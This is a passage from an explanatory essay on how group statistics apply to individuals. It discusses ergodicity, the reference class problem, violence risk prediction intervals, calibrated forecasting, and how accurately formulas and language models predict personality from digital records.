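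The Big Five also come from comparing people with one another. Some prominent defenders of the five traits have assumed that the same structure exists inside each person, claiming for example that extraversion "causes party-going in individuals". Hamaker and Hoekstra describe a test of this assumption in which people filled in a Big Five questionnaire every day and researchers analysed each person's answers separately. Most people's answers varied along fewer than five dimensions, and the dimensions differed from person to person. The five traits can therefore be a good way to compare people even if a given person does not have five corresponding mechanisms.

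Nevertheless, the assumption is common. In *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues drew that conclusion from a year of articles in three major journals.

### What repeated measurements show

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how much group-level and individual-level results differ. They reanalysed six studies that had recorded the same people many times. Five were clinical, on conditions such as anxiety, depression and personality disorders, and the sixth was a Dutch diary project open to the public. In most of the studies, people rated their moods one to ten times a day. One study recorded heart rate and how it changed with breathing.

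Such data form a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Fisher and colleagues calculated correlations for nine pairs of variables, six of which appear here, in two directions. They correlated one person's moods over time, down a column, and the moods of all the people on one occasion, along a row, as in an ordinary survey.

| Variables | Across people | Within a person, on average | SD of individuals' correlations |
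|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .75 | .47 | .23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | .71 | .40 | .22 |
| Fear and avoidance | .46 | .23 | .23 |
| Positive and negative mood, people with personality disorders | .01 | .05 | .23 |
| Positive and negative mood, people with depression | −.26 | −.33 | .28 |
| Energetic positive and negative moods, Dutch public | −.43 | −.39 | .22 |

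None of the nine pairs showed a reversal like the one in the example of Kim, Ana and Ben. The correlation across people was either close to the one within the average person or clearly stronger. Depressed mood and worry correlated .71 across people but only .40 within the average person, probably because people who are generally more depressed also worry more.

Individuals' correlations varied widely around these averages, from −.11 to .89 for depressed mood and worry. Some of that variation is chance, but if everyone's true correlation had been .40, chance would have produced an SD of only about .07 over the roughly 130 occasions, and the actual SD was .22. If the correlations between fear and avoidance follow a bell curve, about one person in six had a negative one. A therapist who treats avoidance to reduce a patient's fear would want to know whether that patient is one of them, though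 a correlation alone would not show whether the treatment will work.

Fisher and colleagues found that the averages of 14 of 15 variables were similar at the group and individual levels, but the spread was much greater among individuals. Correlations calculated within each person had an SD two to four times as large as those calculated across people on each occasion. Fisher's team concluded that researchers may overestimate how accurately group results describe individuals.

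Both halves of that comparison are less informative than they look. Averaging a complete table by rows or by columns gives the same overall average, so the similar averages follow largely from arithmetic. The spread of the group's average across occasions is mainly sampling error, which depends on how many people took part. One person's depressed mood typically varied by 22 points over time, while the group's average varied by 2.8 points between occasions. Sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 2.5 points, which is 22 divided by the square root of the 78 participants. With ten times as many participants, the group figure would have fallen to about a third, and the ratio between the two figures would have roughly tripled without any change in anyone's moods.

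Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan made this objection in a letter to the journal, arguing that a squared standard error does not measure individual differences. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia responded in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* by discussing how unstable cross-sectional estimates are over time. The objection seems right about the "two to four times" figure, but it does not affect the large differences between individuals in the table.

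### Is ergodicity necessary?

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals "only" if the process is ergodic, as Molenaar's argument also requires. Adolf and Fried replied that this is too strong in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. Ergodicity guarantees that every statistic is the same for the group and the individual, but a particular statistic can match without it. For example, the energetic moods of the Dutch public correlated about −.4 both across the group and within individuals, although people surely differed in their average mood.

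Adolf and Fried prefer to think of a continuum. Two levels that disagree at first may agree once researchers adjust for the ways in which people differ or change, and Adolf and Fried call this "conditional equivalence". If we subtract Kim's, Ana's and Ben's own averages from their records, all nine records fall on one line, and the pattern for Ana and Ben also holds for Kim. Adolf and Fried acknowledge that real data might need adjustment for so many variables that little of general interest remains.

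Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher (2019) answered in *Reply to Adolf and Fried*, whose subtitle pairs conditional equivalence with "imperatives for person-level science". The two positions differ little in practice. We could make the adjustment for Kim, Ana and Ben only because we had several days of data from each of them, and the 2018 paper had already advised researchers who survey people once to follow some of them over time. Adolf and Fried's reply changes the default conclusion. A failure of ergodicity is a reason to check whether a result applies to individuals, but it doesn't prove that the result won't.

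#### Learning about causes by comparing people

A randomised experiment can be informative about processes within people even if each person takes part only once. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, ask whether being talkative makes people happier. For one person on one day, the effect is the difference between how happy the person would be after talking a lot and after talking little. Nobody can observe both outcomes. But if researchers could assign people at random to a talkative day or a quiet one, the difference in average happiness between the two groups would estimate the average of the individual effects. It would not show whether the effect on a particular person differs from that average.

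Following Kim over time also doesn't show whether talking makes Kim happier. Kim may be more talkative and happier on days with a party, even if talking has no effect on happiness. Rohrer and Murayama explain that comparing one person's days with each other removes the influence of stable differences between people, such as childhood circumstances, but not of things that change from day to day.

Even without an experiment, comparisons between people can provide evidence against a theory about individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) point out in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with nonsmokers. They propose that psychologists write their theories as equations or computer models of how one person works. Researchers could then simulate many people who differ in specified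 ways and check which patterns appear between the simulated people and within each one.

One theory about conversation is that talking gives people energy. Another is that talking tires people, but energetic people seek more company. Both can produce a positive correlation between people's average talking and average energy, so that correlation is not enough to choose between them. A negative correlation would have counted against the first theory. Borsboom and Haslbeck call this way of testing theories indirect inference, and accept that it is weaker than estimating a process directly because several theories usually fit the data.

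Researchers in other fields have begun to address the problem. In *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Mattoni and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the brain processes their field studies are neither homogeneous nor stationary. They recommend supplementing the usual comparisons between people with precision imaging, which collects a large amount of brain data from each participant.

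### What this means for Kim's extraversion

A correlation across people can help estimate an individual's place in a population, although Molenaar's argument is sometimes taken to mean that it has no bearing on an individual. Lamiell (2024), in *On Persons, Populations, and Causal Mechanisms*, describes the knowledge that population studies produce as "inherently demographic". That is true in a sense, but Kim's place in a population is also a demographic fact, and the phone recording was supposed to help us estimate it.

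Suppose a fourth person, Dee, comes from the same population as Kim, Ana and Ben and talks for 5 hours a day on average. In that group, average energy equals average hours plus one, so the best guess for Dee's average energy is 6. The guess is sound even though talking tires everyone in the group, because both the guess and the evidence for it are about differences between people. But if Dee plans to talk for an hour more than usual tomorrow, we should predict an energy of 5 for that day, whereas someone who used the correlation across people would predict 7.

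Like the first guess about Dee, the estimate that Kim's extraversion is 0.6 SD above average doesn't depend on extraversion working the same way in everyone. But its prediction interval is as wide as before, and if Kim's habits are changing, this month's estimate may not hold next year.

The argument does undermine the explanations and advice that people tend to add to such an estimate. The correlation of .30 does not support the statement "Kim talks so much because Kim is extraverted", which sounds like it describes a cause within Kim, or the advice "Kim should talk more to become more outgoing", which is a prediction about what would happen if Kim changed.

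Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a trait could cause differences between people without causing anything within a person. Naftali Weinberger argued that if a trait causes anything, it must do so within a person. In reply, Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, defended a causal reading of the standard models, which describe differences between people. If Weinberger is right, the claim that extraversion causes talking is about individuals, and comparing people is not enough to support it.

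Some psychologists now start by studying individuals. *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics* (Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues, 2025) separates claims that hold for each person from claims that hold for a population as a whole, and cites work by Emorie Beck and Joshua Jackson as an example of research on patterns specific to one person. Beck and Jackson have also built a separate model for each of about a hundred students, using the student's own repeated survey answers to predict when they would feel lonely, procrastinate or study. The predictions were often accurate, and the most useful predictors varied greatly between students.

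Kim could use a model of this kind to learn much that the correlation of .30 cannot show, such as whether a day of meetings usually leads to a quiet evening. However, the model would need many records from Kim, and those records alone could not show whether Kim is an extravert, because that requires comparing Kim with other people.

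## Which group a person belongs to, and whether one person has a probability

Any estimate about Kim depends on which group we compare Kim with. The estimates so far used the general public. But suppose Kim is also a student, works night shifts and spends most of the day speaking a second language. Researchers have studied each of these groups as carefully as the general public, and the four studies lead to four estimates for Kim.

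| Comparison group | Kim's conversation time within the group | Correlation with extraversion | Group's average extraversion | Best guess for Kim | Chance that Kim is more extraverted than the average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | +2 SD | .30 | 0 | +0.6 | 74% |
| Students | +1 SD | .30 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 66% |
| Night-shift workers | +3 SD | .30 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 80% |
| Second-language speakers | +2 SD | .10 | 0 | +0.2 | 58% |

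The figures are made up and based on the assumption that extraversion varies equally within each group. Kim stands out less among students, who talk a lot, and more among night-shift workers, who have few people to talk to. Among second-language speakers, conversation time depends mostly on fluency, so it is weak evidence of extraversion.

None of the four studies is wrong, and Kim belongs to all four groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequencies we use to give an individual a probability. John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). It also arises in medicine. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid models using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

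Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a philosophers' puzzle about a man called Alfred, who went to a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only person in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as one of the crowd, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a former Scout.

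The puzzle can be solved with these particular numbers. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people who paid, but only ten did, so one must have been both a Scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would remain unsolved.

### Why not match people on everything?

We could compare Kim only with students who work nights in a second language, and then also match on age, home town and whatever else we know. The statistician Philip Dawid considers this approach in *On Individual Risk* (2014), where he asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next year. An insurer can find people who share Sam's age, sex and smoking habits and count how many of them died. Each further fact makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer people, until only Sam remains.

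The data run out quickly as the group is defined more narrowly. Suppose a study has 10,000 participants and each yes-or-no fact about Kim halves the number who match. After five facts, about 310 people remain, and a percentage estimated from them has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. After ten facts, about ten people remain, and the margin is about 30 points. After fourteen, probably nobody in the study matches, although fourteen facts are far too few to make Kim unique.

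Narrowing the group would be more promising if the estimate approached a stable value as we added facts. Dawid calls that value the "deep" risk, but he sees no clear reason to expect one and little evidence that it exists. If we knew enough about the coin, the thumb and the air, we might predict a coin toss perfectly, and the probability of heads would no longer be one half. Similarly, a complete description of Kim would include how extraverted Kim is, leaving nothing to estimate.

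A statistical model can produce an estimate for a combination of characteristics that nobody in the data has. For example, it might add the usual effect of night work to the usual effect of being a student. But this assumes that night work affects students as it affects everyone else, which nobody can check using data that include no students who work nights. Roth and Tolbert argue that fitting a model amounts to forming groups automatically, so it does not avoid the problem.

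Using data about the person's own past doesn't avoid this problem either. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his chance of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both estimates seem reasonable, but they will usually differ. A better estimate would use both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid thinks it is far from obvious how to combine them.

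### Ways of choosing a group

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics. This is sensible when each group contains the next, as with students, part-time students and part-time students of law. But students and night-shift workers only overlap, so neither group is narrower in the required sense. Reichenbach accepted that his rule gives no answer in such cases and that we would need data on people who belong to both groups. Reliability is also a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide whether data on 40 people who closely resemble the person are better than data on 4,000 who resemble them loosely.

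In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) argues that we can often estimate the frequency in a narrow group from the frequency in a broader one, so we can use the narrower group even without direct data on it. But the estimate relies on the narrow group being typical of the broad one, and people often want a narrower group because they suspect it isn't.

Another approach is to ask which facts are relevant. Roth and Tolbert recount an evening when a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few members were. But every attendant wore a uniform, so anybody who noticed that Franklin wasn't wearing one had no reason to consider his race. The philosopher Wesley Salmon generalised this idea. In his view, a group is suitable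 if no further division of it would change the probability. But there are endless ways to divide a group, and no finite set of data is enough to check them all.

Some philosophers look to causes instead. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality. Knowing the causes of a behaviour would help, but psychologists seldom know them. Using only causes would also throw away good evidence. Kim's conversation time, for example, is the best evidence we have, though it is probably more an effect of extraversion than a cause of it.

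Others treat a probability as somebody's degree of belief, measured by the odds at which that person would bet. On this view, two people can give Kim different probabilities without either having chosen the wrong group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that this view doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a group, which affects every theory of probability that offers real guidance on what to believe and do. Someone who is 74% confident that Kim is more extraverted than average still needs a reason for choosing 74% over 58%.

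Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. On this view, Kim has one probability given the student data and another given the night-shift data, but no unconditional probability. The four estimates in the table therefore don't contradict one another. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell us which estimate to rely on.

### An argument about predicting violence

Forensic psychologists have argued over whether group statistics can give an individual a probability at all. Many of them use actuarial instruments to score a person on a fixed list of facts and see how many previously studied people with similar scores went on to commit violence. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, has twelve items and sorts people into nine levels of risk. Its developers followed 618 people, of whom 192 committed further violence.

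In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke published two margins of error for each category, one for the group and one for an individual. They wrote that the individual margins were so wide that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals. The table shows three of the nine categories. Its last column gives narrower intervals for the same groups, which two critics calculated later.

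| Category | Committed further violence | 95% interval for the group | 95% interval for "an individual" | Critics' 95% interval for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 71 (8%) | 4–17% | 0–82% | 5–10% |
| 5 | 41 of 116 (35%) | 27–44% | 3–91% | 27–35% |
| 8 | 22 of 29 (76%) | 58–88% | 12–99% | 66–80% |

Hart and colleagues calculated both of their columns with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 for estimating a proportion:

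interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion observed, n is the number of people observed and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the group in category 5 they entered p = .35 and n = 116. For an individual they kept p = .35 but changed n to 1.

Wilson's formula gives nearly the same result as adding four imaginary people to the data, two who commit violence and two who don't, and then calculating an ordinary margin of error. Adding four people to a group of 116 changes the result very little, but when n is 1, they make up four of the five data points. This is why the "individual" intervals are so wide and so alike, whatever category the person is in.

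They explained the method with a card game in which a player wins unless the card is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99%, which they took to mean that the player cannot be confident of winning. They were right about that, but the chance of winning a single deal is still exactly 75%, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds.

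#### The replies

Mossman and Sellke (2007) wrote in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* that the individual intervals "pile nonsense on top of meaninglessness". The 35% came from 116 people, so using it in a formula as if it came from one person has no meaning. They also asked what "individual risk" could refer to if all we know about a man is his category. Hart and colleagues, who had called the calculation ad hoc from the start, now admitted some of its faults but pleaded "duress", because the instruments' developers had not used methods that allowed a better calculation.

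In *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008) replied that more than 40 evaluations, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, had found that this instrument and a related one predicted violence well. They called the superiority of such instruments "undeniable" and cited Grove and Meehl against the idea that basing decisions about individuals on such groupings is unscientific. Hart and colleagues answered that, in Grove and Meehl's review, formal rules had outperformed clinical judgement in only about 45% of the studies, and that Grove and Meehl themselves considered the choice of reference class "a real problem, not a fallacious objection".

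Cooke and Michie then tried a different formula, one for predicting a measured quantity such as a person's weight, and again got intervals that ran almost from 0 to 100%. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard explained in 2010 why this was inevitable. A person either commits violence or doesn't, so a range that has to cover 95% of possible outcomes must include both violence and no violence whenever the probability lies between 5% and 95%. They imagined a test that divides offenders perfectly into a group with a 94% risk and a group with a 6% risk. Such a test would revolutionise the prison system, but it would give every offender the same individual interval. By the same standard, a psychiatrist's opinion that a patient is "low risk" would also be worthless.

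The most thorough reply is Imrey and Dawid (2015), *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. They note that entering n = 1 and p = .13, as Hart and colleagues did for another instrument, describes a study in which 13% of a single person committed violence, which is impossible. Even with real data, the formula fails for a single observation. If a person's true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time. They also narrowed the group intervals (last column of the table) by using the fact that risk rises steadily from one category to the next, and more data would narrow them further.

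But more data of this kind would never produce an interval for an individual's own risk. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In the first, everyone has a 60% risk of committing violence. In the second, 60% of people are certain to commit violence and 40% never will. If we draw two people at random and observe each once, there is a 36% chance that both commit violence, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. These chances are the same for both populations, and however many people we drew, each possible result would be equally likely in either population.

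We could tell the populations apart only by observing the same people repeatedly. In the second population, each person would behave the same way every time, while in the first, most people's records would be mixed. Researchers can make such repeated observations for migraines or epileptic seizures, but for serious violence this is neither possible nor desirable. We therefore cannot tell whether a group average such as 35% comes from people whose own risks are all near 35% or from people whose risks differ enormously. Imrey and Dawid call such a figure an "individualized" risk to distinguish it from an individual one.

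### Betting on pennies

In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, Mossman (2015) shows how such an average can still guide a decision about a single case. In his example, two sisters, Mary and Kathy, inherit nine jars of pennies. Each evening their brother draws pennies from the jars, and the sisters bet on whether each penny came from the Denver mint. A ticket pays a dollar if it did and nothing otherwise. One sister names a price for the ticket, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price, so the first sister's safest price is her best estimate of the probability.

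After 618 draws, the sisters' results match the violence data exactly. Jar 4 has produced 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, and Mary values its ticket at 17 cents. Kathy knows that Denver pennies became steadily rarer over the years their aunt collected them, so she uses the results from all nine jars to estimate the trend and is happy to buy at 17 cents. Both sisters use group data to bet on one penny, and neither claims to know where it came from.

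Suppose a third player thinks the jar is irrelevant when betting on a single penny and prices every ticket at 31 cents, the overall rate. Mary would buy this player's tickets for jar 9, which she values at about 95 cents because all nine pennies drawn from it came from Denver. She would sell the player tickets for jar 1, which she values at about 4 cents. The third player would soon lose a lot of money.

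The story is a convincing answer to the claim that group rates are useless for individuals, partly because every penny is drawn from a labelled jar and then returned to it. But a new prisoner may differ from the people in the original study, and Mossman accepts that the rate of violence for a given score varies from place to place. Kathy had better information than Mary, so the two sisters had different probabilities for the same penny.

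Hart and colleagues were therefore wrong about the intervals but had grounds for some of their worries. Even an exact risk of 35% leaves the outcome for one person very uncertain. The person's own tendency to violence may be far above or below the group's average, and data on single outcomes cannot show by how much. It may also be unclear whether the person belongs in that group. Imrey and Dawid add that two instruments can give different estimates for the same person, with no objective reason to prefer either. These worries also apply to clinicians' opinions. They don't justify thinking that a person in category 8 is no more dangerous than one in category 2.

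### Does Kim have a probability?

Whether somebody will commit violence may depend partly on chance, such as who insults them next month. But Kim already has a particular level of extraversion, so the 74% chance that Kim is more extraverted than average can only describe the uncertainty of somebody who knows Kim's conversation time and little else.

Dawid argues that all individual probabilities depend on information in this way, and he denies that people have "objective" risks for us to discover. We can still judge some opinions better than others by testing a forecaster's probabilities against what happens. A weather forecaster's probabilities should at least be calibrated, with rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Calibration is a weak test, though, because a forecaster who always says 50% will pass if it rains every second day.

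Dawid therefore requires forecasts to match the outcomes in every subset of cases that we can pick out using the forecaster's own information. A forecaster who always says 50% fails this test when we look only at days that follow a dry day. Dawid showed that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts become practically identical in the long run.

This comes close to giving individuals a correct probability, but it has limits. Because the agreement holds only in the long run, we could change any one person's forecast without failing a test. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass. The correct values also change with the information we have. Imagine 100 people with Kim's conversation time, each with a 74% chance of being more extraverted than average. If they all filled in an excellent questionnaire, about 74 of those chances would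 rise toward 100% and about 26 would fall toward zero. The earlier 74% is the average of the new figures, so it was not a mistake, but it would be foolish to keep using it for someone whose questionnaire we had seen.

Someone who forecasts from a very detailed description of a person has few similar cases to test the forecast against. Dawid suggests that a court assessing a prisoner for parole might therefore prefer a forecast based on a few agreed facts. It would be less specific to the prisoner, but people could check how accurate such forecasts had been.

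### When two good models disagree

Companies and hospitals use models to make predictions about thousands of people at once, and two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about many of them. One model might give Kim a 70% chance of being more extraverted than average, and the other 45%. Roth and Tolbert think having many cases makes this disagreement easier to resolve. They describe a procedure they introduced with Scott Weinstein in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022).

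The procedure first collects the people for whom the two models differ substantially, splits them by which model gives the higher probability, and takes the larger group. Suppose this group has 1,200 people, to whom model A gives an average probability of 60% and model B gives 40%. At least one model must be wrong about the group's average by 10 points or more. If tests show that 45% of these people are more extraverted than average, A is 15 points too high. Researchers then lower all of A's predictions for the group by 15 points, so Kim's 70% becomes 55%.

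The correction lowers A's average squared error within the group by .15², or .0225. The researchers then look for the next large group on which the models disagree. Every correction reduces the error by at least a certain amount and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. By then, the models agree about nearly everyone. Ignoring constant factors, Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly good models within 5 points of each other for 95% of people.

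*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable. It also discusses Du and colleagues' extension of the procedure, which makes the models agree on the best action for each person as well as on the prediction.

So nobody has to accept two equally good models that contradict each other about a large share of the population. But Kim could be among the 5% about whom the models still disagree. Even if they agree about Kim, both may be wrong, particularly if neither uses the fact that Kim works nights. The correction from 70% to 55% improved predictions on average across the 1,200 people, but it made Kim's prediction worse if Kim is an extravert. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't solve the reference class problem for one person.

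### Right for most people, wrong for people like Kim

Suppose a method is right 90% of the time when it judges whether someone is more extraverted than average. Kim might reasonably expect a 90% chance of a correct judgement, but the method could be much more accurate for one group of people than for another.

| | People | Correct judgements | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 900 | 855 | 95% |
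| Night-shift workers | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

For night-shift workers such as Kim, the method does worse than tossing a coin. Nobody would notice this from the overall figure of 90%, and a larger study would only make that figure more precise.

Prediction intervals have the same weakness. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the older patients.

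Statisticians can guarantee the overall figure with very few assumptions by using split conformal prediction. They fit a model to half of their data and use it to predict the other half. If the second half has 999 people, they rank the 999 errors by size and use the 950th smallest as the margin around every new prediction. The error for a new person from the same population is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so the interval will contain that person's true value at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, although the intervals will then be wide. But the 95% is an average over the whole population.

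Kim would prefer a guarantee for people with Kim's own characteristics. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the population. Suppose a method has at least 95% coverage for every possible set of characteristics, whatever the population is like. If the characteristics include a finely measured quantity such as conversation time, practically nobody matches Kim exactly, and the method's intervals must be infinitely long on average. The data contain nobody exactly like Kim, and without assumptions, people who talk precisely as much as Kim could differ completely from those who talk a minute more or less.

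Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude method is to use intervals that miss only 0.5% of people overall. Even if all those people are in the same tenth of the population, the intervals still cover 95% of that tenth. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions, no method can do substantially better.

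Kim's original interval runs from −1.3 to +2.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% coverage would widen it to about −2.1 to +3.3. To protect every subgroup as small as 1% of the population, it would have to run from −2.7 to +3.9. Both wider intervals exceed the ordinary 95% range for somebody we know nothing about. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later proofs of similar limits for estimating the average or median outcome of people with given characteristics, as well as attempts to find partial guarantees.

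More modest guarantees are still possible. Barber and colleagues show that a method's guarantee can hold for each subgroup in a limited collection chosen in advance, such as groups of similar patients, although this gets harder as the collection becomes more complex. Researchers can also assume that people with similar characteristics have similar outcomes, which lets them learn about Kim from people who talk almost as much.

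Kim's original interval depended on the even stronger assumptions of a straight-line relation and an equal spread. Researchers could check part of this by recruiting a few hundred night-shift workers and counting how many have extraversion levels inside their predicted intervals. If close to 95% do, Kim has a better reason to trust the interval, at least as a night-shift worker, but could still ask whether the same holds for students who work nights.

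## How well models predict the personality of new people

Researchers can test a model by trying it on new people, whose data nobody used to build it. Counting how many night-shift workers fall inside their predicted intervals is one such test. Kim is new in this sense. Models usually do worse on new people than on the original sample, sometimes so much worse that predictions would be more accurate without the model. A published accuracy is therefore relevant to Kim only if the researchers measured it on new people, preferably people like Kim.

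For years, the models that predict personality were formulas that researchers fitted to digital traces such as call records or Facebook activity. More recently, researchers have also used large language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text, to estimate each person's traits from their words.

### Fitting a model to luck

Suppose researchers collect 20 measures of phone use from 100 people, such as the number of calls, the length of messages and the time of the last message at night. They then find the weighted sum of these measures that best fits the people's extraversion scores. This sum explains 25% of the variance in the scores (R² = .25), so it correlates .50 with them.

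Most of this is due to overfitting, which means that the search picks weights that match chance patterns in these 100 people. If a few very shy people in the sample happen to send messages late at night, late messages will count against extraversion, even if the two are unrelated in other people. With 100 people, 20 columns of random numbers would explain about 20% of the variance on average.

A standard correction, adjusted R², estimates what would remain without the luck:

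adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of measures. The result is 1 − .75 × 99/79, or about .06, which corresponds to a correlation of about .25.

Even .06 is too optimistic for Kim, because it assumes the best possible weights, which the researchers could find only by studying the whole population. They estimated their weights from 100 people. If the measures follow bell curves, the formula's predictions would correlate only about .12 with the extraversion of new people. The predictions would also be too extreme, and their average squared error would be about 19% larger than if the researchers predicted that everybody is average.

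Statisticians call this loss of accuracy shrinkage, and they use the same word for deliberately moving estimates toward an average. The two are related because moving the weights toward zero is a common remedy for overfitting. A larger sample also reduces overfitting. With 10,000 people and the same 20 measures, the correction would lower an R² of .25 by less than .002.

Researchers can also measure the loss directly. They fit the model to some of the people and test how well it predicts the rest. The test is fair as long as nobody uses data from the rest to choose between versions of the model.

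Language models overfit too. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined one that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on people's answers in 170 social science studies. In those studies, the model explained 7.6% of the differences between people's answers to the same question, about five times the 1.5% that an ordinary model without the extra training explained. In 40 studies that the researchers had held back from training, it explained 0.7%, less than the ordinary model's 1.8%.

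### Other platforms, languages and years

Testing a model on people held back from training guards against results that are due to luck in the sample, but those people still use the same platform, speak the same language and live in the same year as the people it was trained on. If a model learned in 2012 that extraverts make a lot of phone calls, today it would probably classify many sociable people as introverts because they send voice messages instead. A test on held-back people from 2012 would not have revealed this problem.

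People may also come across differently on different platforms. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* describes evidence that active users of social networks are more open, conscientious and extraverted online than offline. A model trained on their posts might therefore misjudge them from their work emails.

Language and culture could matter in the same way, though few researchers have compared them directly. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) review studies in several languages in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*. Derner and colleagues asked 155 Czech participants to write four short letters each. Partners and strangers both judged the participants' traits better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 often rated people "high" and rarely "low". Yan and colleagues obtained correlations of .3 to .5 with Chinese counselling conversations. These studies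 differ in far more than language, so we cannot tell from them how much accuracy a model would lose by moving from one language to another.

### From Facebook Likes to language models

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, made this kind of prediction famous. The researchers had data from about 58,000 Facebook users, including the pages each user had "liked". As *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains, they condensed some 55,000 Likes into 100 components, which are roughly patterns of taste. Having so many fewer predictors greatly reduces the danger of overfitting. They also tested their predictions on users whose data had not been used to fit the model.

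News reports concentrated on yes-or-no attributes. The model distinguished Black from white Americans with 95% accuracy, gay from straight men with 88% and Democrats from Republicans with 85%. Each figure is the chance that the model would correctly identify which was which, given one person from each category, not the chance that a person it flags belongs to the category. Suppose 5% of men have some attribute, a model distinguishes them from other men with 88% accuracy, and it flags the 5% of men it rates highest. If its ratings follow bell curves, only about 42% of the flagged men will have the attribute.

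The same Likes predicted personality much less well. The predictions correlated .43 with openness, .40 with extraversion and about .30 with each of the other three traits. At a correlation of .40, the model would put two randomly chosen people in the right order of extraversion 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 88% and 95% accuracy figures associated with the claim that "Facebook knows you" are not for personality.

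Later work with digital traces gave similar figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations ranging from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. Adding demographic data such as age and sex improved some of the predictions.

Language models then removed the need to fit a formula. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, took 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and gave each user's last 200 status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models behind ChatGPT. They asked the models to score each user from 1 to 5 on each trait. On average, these scores correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, or .29 overall. Earlier models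 trained for this purpose on the same kind of text had averaged .37.

A general chatbot came impressively close to specialised models without any training for the task. But .29 is almost exactly the correlation between Kim's conversation time and extraversion, so 200 status updates are about as informative about a person as Kim's phone recording.

Peters and Matz also found that the scores were less accurate for men than for women on several traits. GPT-4 rated women as more extraverted and conscientious than men, although the questionnaires showed no such difference. The models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, so a man could get a misleading score even when the model ranked him fairly among men. The posts date from 2007 to 2012, and Peters and Matz expect better results from newer posts, which are closer to the text the models were trained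 on.

### Can a language model judge somebody as well as a friend can?

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). People in one of its two samples said whatever came into their heads, and those in the other kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models used the transcripts to predict how each speaker would answer a personality questionnaire.

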